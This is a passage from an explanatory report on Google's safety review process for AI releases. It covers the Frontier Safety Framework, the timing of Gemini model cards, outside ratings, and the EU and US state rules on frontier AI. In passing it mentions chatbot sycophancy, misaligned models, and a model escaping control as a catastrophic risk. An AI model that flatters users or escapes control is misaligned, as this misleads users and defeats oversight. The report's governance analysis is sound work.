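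Google also has no settled outside standard to adopt. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that developers need security experts to define the threats. Until they do, it is unclear which tools need controlled access, who should control it and who should get it. The consortium wants a US government task force or a new federal agency to develop these definitions. Restricting every biology model in the meantime would be a poor solution because it would also hold back researchers who want to improve the tools.

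In robotics, Google relies partly on earlier reviews. In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations and says that earlier impact assessments, including those for Gemini Robotics 1.5, "remain relevant".

Reusing an assessment is sensible when the dangers are the same, but a robot can injure people in ways a language model cannot, such as by dropping a heavy box on them. Google prohibits customers from using its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation, which limits the danger if customers comply. Someone still needs to check how each new robotics model differs from the last one.

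### Counting rivals' weaker safeguards

The Framework allows a comparison like the AlphaFold team's for frontier models that have reached a misuse threshold. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

The clause does not excuse Google from testing a model or writing a safety case. It is also rightly absent from the factors for misalignment, because a competitor's misaligned model does not make Google's safer.

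For misuse, the clause can go wrong even if Google's safeguards are better than its rival's. Suppose the rival's filters stop 90% of serious attackers, so 10% succeed. Google then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 95%. Attackers can now try both. If the two sets of filters fail independently, the share of attackers who fail against both is:

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

The other 14.5% succeed. Google's model is the safer of the two, but its release has increased the number of successful attackers by almost half.

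But if everyone who can get past Google's filters can also get past the rival's, 10% succeed both before and after the release, as the clause assumes. Assessors therefore need to know how far the weaknesses overlap, not just that the rival has weaker filters. They can find this out by trying the same attacks on both models.

The comparison can also go out of date. If the rival repairs its filters a month later, Google's model may become the easier target, and the argument for releasing it would no longer hold. Google says it may update its assessments after monitoring and incidents, but it does not list a competitor's improvement as a reason to do so.

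The clause is most convincing when the rival's model has open weights, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Refusing to release a similar model would then deny it to legitimate users and do little to stop attackers. If the rival can change its filters overnight, the comparison should be only a small part of the case for release, and Google should repeat the comparison regularly.

### A little harm to very many people

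Some harms are serious only in total. A chatbot that is always available can comfort a lonely person, but it can also lead some people to depend on it and see their friends less, even though no single conversation would look like a catastrophe.

The Framework's threshold for manipulation probably does not cover users becoming dependent on a chatbot. It requires "additional expected harm at severe scale" in particular high-stakes situations. Google does not define "severe scale", so someone could argue that the combined effect on millions of users qualifies. But Google also defines misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm, and there may be no threat actor when a user becomes dependent.

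Google has known about the danger since its AI Principles reviews of LaMDA and Bard. In February 2026 it named relationships and the mental wellbeing of AI users as research topics. It also reported that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic, which may help, because it is easier to prefer a chatbot to a friend if the chatbot always agrees with you. Google's content policies cover suicide and self-harm.

The risk has a name, and people at Google are studying it, but the public documents do not specify how a reviewer should measure dependence or what level of it would delay a launch.

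Testing before launch is unlikely to provide the answer. If a chatbot made 0.2% of its 500 million users seriously dependent, that would be a million people. A trial with 1,000 people would have about two cases on average, and a 14% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of having none. Even two cases would be hard to distinguish from people who were already isolated, and dependence may take months to develop.

Monitoring after launch is therefore the best reply. Google collects user feedback, studies usage logs for patterns, and follows social media. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be misleading here, since a dependent user may well love the product. Logs are more promising because they can show that someone talks to a chatbot for six hours every night. But that person might be practicing a language, and reading private conversations to find out would be a serious intrusion. Surveying willing users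 over several months would give better evidence.

Google may already do this kind of research, but it has not published a rule requiring it to change the product when a result is worrying. Google says it may add TCLs in other areas. A TCL for manipulation could cover harm below the severe level, and it would help if it came with such a rule. To cover emotional dependence, it would also have to apply when nobody is trying to manipulate the user.

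## Checking from outside whether a release was fully reviewed

Outsiders can check whether Google published the documents it promised for a release, when it published them, and whether people outside the company tested the system. These checks are usually enough to confirm that testing took place. They rarely show who weighed the results or whether those people agreed, and outsiders cannot ask Google's reviewers what they thought.

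### What the published documents can establish

The safety report on a frontier model gives more detail than the model card, where Google DeepMind only summarizes the results. A reader can check the headings in Google's report on Argon, for example, to see whether it includes an expected test. The annual reports are less useful for judging one release. The 2026 edition describes Google's stress tests and safety filters in general terms, without tying them to a particular launch (Google, 2026).

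*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* analyzes safety documents from four developers, including two documents on Gemini 3 Pro, and offers a good standard for reading them. A reader should be able to follow the reasoning from the test results to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader can only partly trace how the company reached its judgment.

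The last step, judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, is the hardest for outsiders to follow. Suppose a report states that a model completed four of ten difficult hacking tasks, that filters blocked 97% of malicious requests, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Another laboratory could try to reproduce the first two results. The third depends on how much risk Google was willing to accept, so nobody outside can check it without knowing that standard.

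Outside testers can confirm that results are real, but readers need to know who the testers were and what each one found. In a discussion of the Gemini 3 documents in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, one writer asked why the documents didn't name the outside testers, since known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day. Google did name some testers for Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere, including Apollo Research, but a list of names doesn't let a reader match a tester to a finding.

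Because the review files are not public, dissent mostly comes out through leaks and resignations, as it did with Bard. Refused launches are even harder to see, because model cards describe models that Google released. The public might not be able to tell from the cards whether reviewers blocked two launches in a year or fifty.

Google publishes less about its company-wide reviews than about its frontier evaluations. It organizes its frontier reports around the Framework's thresholds, but it does not appear to publish anything equivalent for individual AI Principles reviews. For a new product feature, an outsider may have only a blog post describing the feature's safeguards.

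### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before it published any of the model's safety documents:

- **March 25, 2025:** Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use and published no information about safety testing, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.
- **April 2:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming".
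- **April 3:** Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental", as PauseAI recounts.
- **April 16:** Google published a model card, 22 days after the release.
- **June 17:** Google published the technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), 84 days after the release.

The model's experimental status was a poor reason to treat it differently, because anyone could use it and Google was promoting it as its most capable yet. Early versions do change quickly, and a long report on one may be out of date within weeks. That would be a good reason to make an exception for a trial with a few hundred testers.

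A correction in May weakens the argument further. Google changed the names in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card and explained that the model it had called "Preview" was the experimental version from March 25. So the April card described a model that people had already been using for three weeks. If Google had finished its tests before the release, as the spokesperson said, it could have published at least a short summary on the day of the release.

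The experimental label could also affect the review itself. Version 2.0 of the Framework, then in force, required Google to approve a safety case before general availability, so Google could release an experimental version before that approval. There is no evidence that Google did this to skip a test.

Critics cited three promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe:

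- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. These were to cover dangerous capabilities, limitations, adversarial tests, and societal risks such as fairness and bias.
- Under a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, it committed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
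- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised transparency about its risk assessments and about how outsiders, including governments, take part in them.

The critics have the better case, because people need a safety report when deciding whether to use a model. Google could still argue that it kept its word by publishing later, since the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline. The Seoul promise was also in doubt because Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

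The White House promise comes closest of the three to covering both of Google's review systems, since it mentions bias as well as dangerous capabilities. A reader could use it to ask for evidence that a Framework report would not contain.

The dispute continued after Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The card describes a plan for one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability, with additional reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The June report was not late by that schedule.

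But Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, worried that Google might stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, Fortune reported. He pointed out that these versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

Google has since published separate model cards for some specialized versions, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025. This partly addresses the concern, though a card is still only a summary.

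### Whether Gemini 4's documents came on time

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card is dated November 18, 2025, the day of the model's release. The record for Gemini 4 is less clear because Google released both models in stages.

Google first gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Dragan and Popa published their safety post on October 13, the date that also appears beside Argon's model card. Partners therefore seem to have had the model for about two weeks before the public could read the main safety documents.

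Carbon, the newest flagship, also went to selected cyber defenders first, between its announcement on October 28 and its general release on November 10. In early November, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, had an entry dated November 5 for another model but none for Carbon. Google had therefore announced Carbon at least a week before its card appeared on the list. It is unconfirmed whether the card arrived with the general release.

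The list also doesn't reliably show delays, because it gives only one date for each card, usually that of the latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, and doesn't show that the card was missing in March and published in April. For older releases, archived copies may show this history.

Google published some evidence when it announced Carbon. According to the directory TrustList, Kavukcuoglu reported that the model, with its guardrails off, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 54.8% on ExploitGym, two cybersecurity benchmarks. These scores show considerable skill, but they don't show whether Carbon reached the cyber CCL. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release, but taking part does not show that it got a good result.

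Selected defenders can also use a specialized cybersecurity version of Carbon with fewer guardrails, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*. Test results for the public version's filters would not necessarily apply to the specialized version.

### Outside ratings and critiques

The broadest outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and company surveys. The table compares Google DeepMind with the two companies that scored higher.

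| Area | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 4.3 | C (2.01) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C | B |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | B+ |

The institute's written findings are more useful here than its grades. It found it unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It also criticized Google DeepMind and three competitors for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally.

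Three of the four indicators behind the C- for governance concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers company structure and mandate, so the grade does not measure how Google approves launches. Experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The evidence stops at June 3, before either Gemini 4 model came out.

In the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI team member raises the same problem of who can block a deployment. The team member also objects that Google promises to involve outsiders only "as needed", without specifying when, in what role or with what information, but still judges version 3.1 better overall than the previous version.

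These two assessments are not wholly independent, because Robert Trager, one of the index's seven experts, also works at GovAI. But anyone can check their shared objection by reading the Framework and looking for a named approver.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* covers disclosure more broadly, scoring Google indicator by indicator. For example, it gave Google zero on disclosing the main sources of user data in its training. The index measures what a company discloses, so a company could score well and still review its launches badly.

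### The case for flexible procedures

Google says it publishes the results that matter and will keep developing the Framework as new risks emerge. It involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". There is good reason to keep some procedures flexible, because biological and cyber risks need different experts and a fixed committee might lack the right ones. Reviewers may also speak more frankly if their objections stay private, and named reviewers could face harassment or pressure from people who want a product released or stopped.

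These arguments better justify keeping reviewers' names and discussions private than leaving their powers undefined. Google could explain who may overrule whom without identifying employees or publishing reviews.

Google may also have a legal reason to be vague. If a law penalizes a company for breaking its own published framework, every precise promise adds to the risk of a violation. Regulators can reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail in these frameworks.

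### What the law requires

The most detailed rules on responsibility are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

The table compares the code with three US state laws. Details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

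| Rules | Main duty relevant to responsibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Assign responsibility for risks at all levels of the organization and describe the allocation in a framework | Systemic risks, mainly the four kinds named in the code |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers internal governance, and follow it | Catastrophic risk |
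| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |

Under the EU code, a company divides responsibility into oversight, day-to-day ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. One way to comply is to give the monitoring role to an executive who does not run research or product development. That would answer much of the criticism of Google's unnamed approver. But the company gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, so regulators could know who is responsible while the public does not.

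The code's four main risks are similar to those in the Framework. Signatories must also consider other large-scale risks where appropriate, including risks to privacy and non-discrimination. The code can therefore cover some of the same subjects as an AI Principles review, but it does not require Google to conduct one for each product or customer deal.

SB 53 is narrower. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a model helping with weapons or escaping control. A company must describe its governance practices but doesn't have to name an approver. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. A fairness reviewer who objected to an image generator would have to rely on other laws.

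California's rules on timing could matter more to outsiders. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. A large developer's report must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. If Google repeated the 22-day delay of 2025 with a model covered by the law, it would probably violate the law. Google might argue that an experimental release is mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment, but that would be hard to argue if anyone could use the model for ordinary work.

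The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google usually doesn't disclose how many operations it used to train a model, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the law covers a particular Gemini model.

The New York law adds faster incident reporting, but an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. The Illinois audits could reveal more about the reviews, because an auditor with access to internal records could check whether the right people approved a release and whether they saw the test results. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors can publish.

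None of the four appears to require the company-wide reviews Google does under its AI Principles. Other laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection still apply to the products, but a company can obey them without an ethics review.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI name their decision-makers

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more specific than Google about who decides. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on whether safeguards were adequate. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

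A company can name its decision-makers without making them independent. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group, and it criticizes Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in version 3.0 of its policy. Outsiders can object precisely to OpenAI's arrangement because they know what it is, whereas they would first have to find out who decides at Google.

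*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits Google with one advantage, which is that readers have fewer promises to compare. Google appears to use one document both as its own safety framework and to meet its legal duties, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks for their legal duties.

### A checklist for any Google release

1. **Identify exactly what Google released.** Note the version, the tools it can use, who has access and the first date anyone outside the company could use it. Treat a version with fewer guardrails as a separate release.
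2. **Compare the dates.** Find the earliest copy of the model card, since the date on Google's list may be that of an update. For a frontier model, look for a safety report as well.
3. **Find the reason it passed.** Check whether the model was below each threshold or whether Google relied on safeguards. If it relied on safeguards, look for evidence that they work in this version.
4. **Look for outside evidence.** Find out who tested the model, whether they did so before release, and whether they have published or confirmed the results.
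5. **Check the product separately.** Look for tests of fairness, privacy and the product's own safeguards. A frontier report cannot stand in for these.
6. **Look for the decision.** Record who approved the release, any conditions they set and any known objections. If Google has not published this, write "not public", and do not count it as either a pass or a failure.
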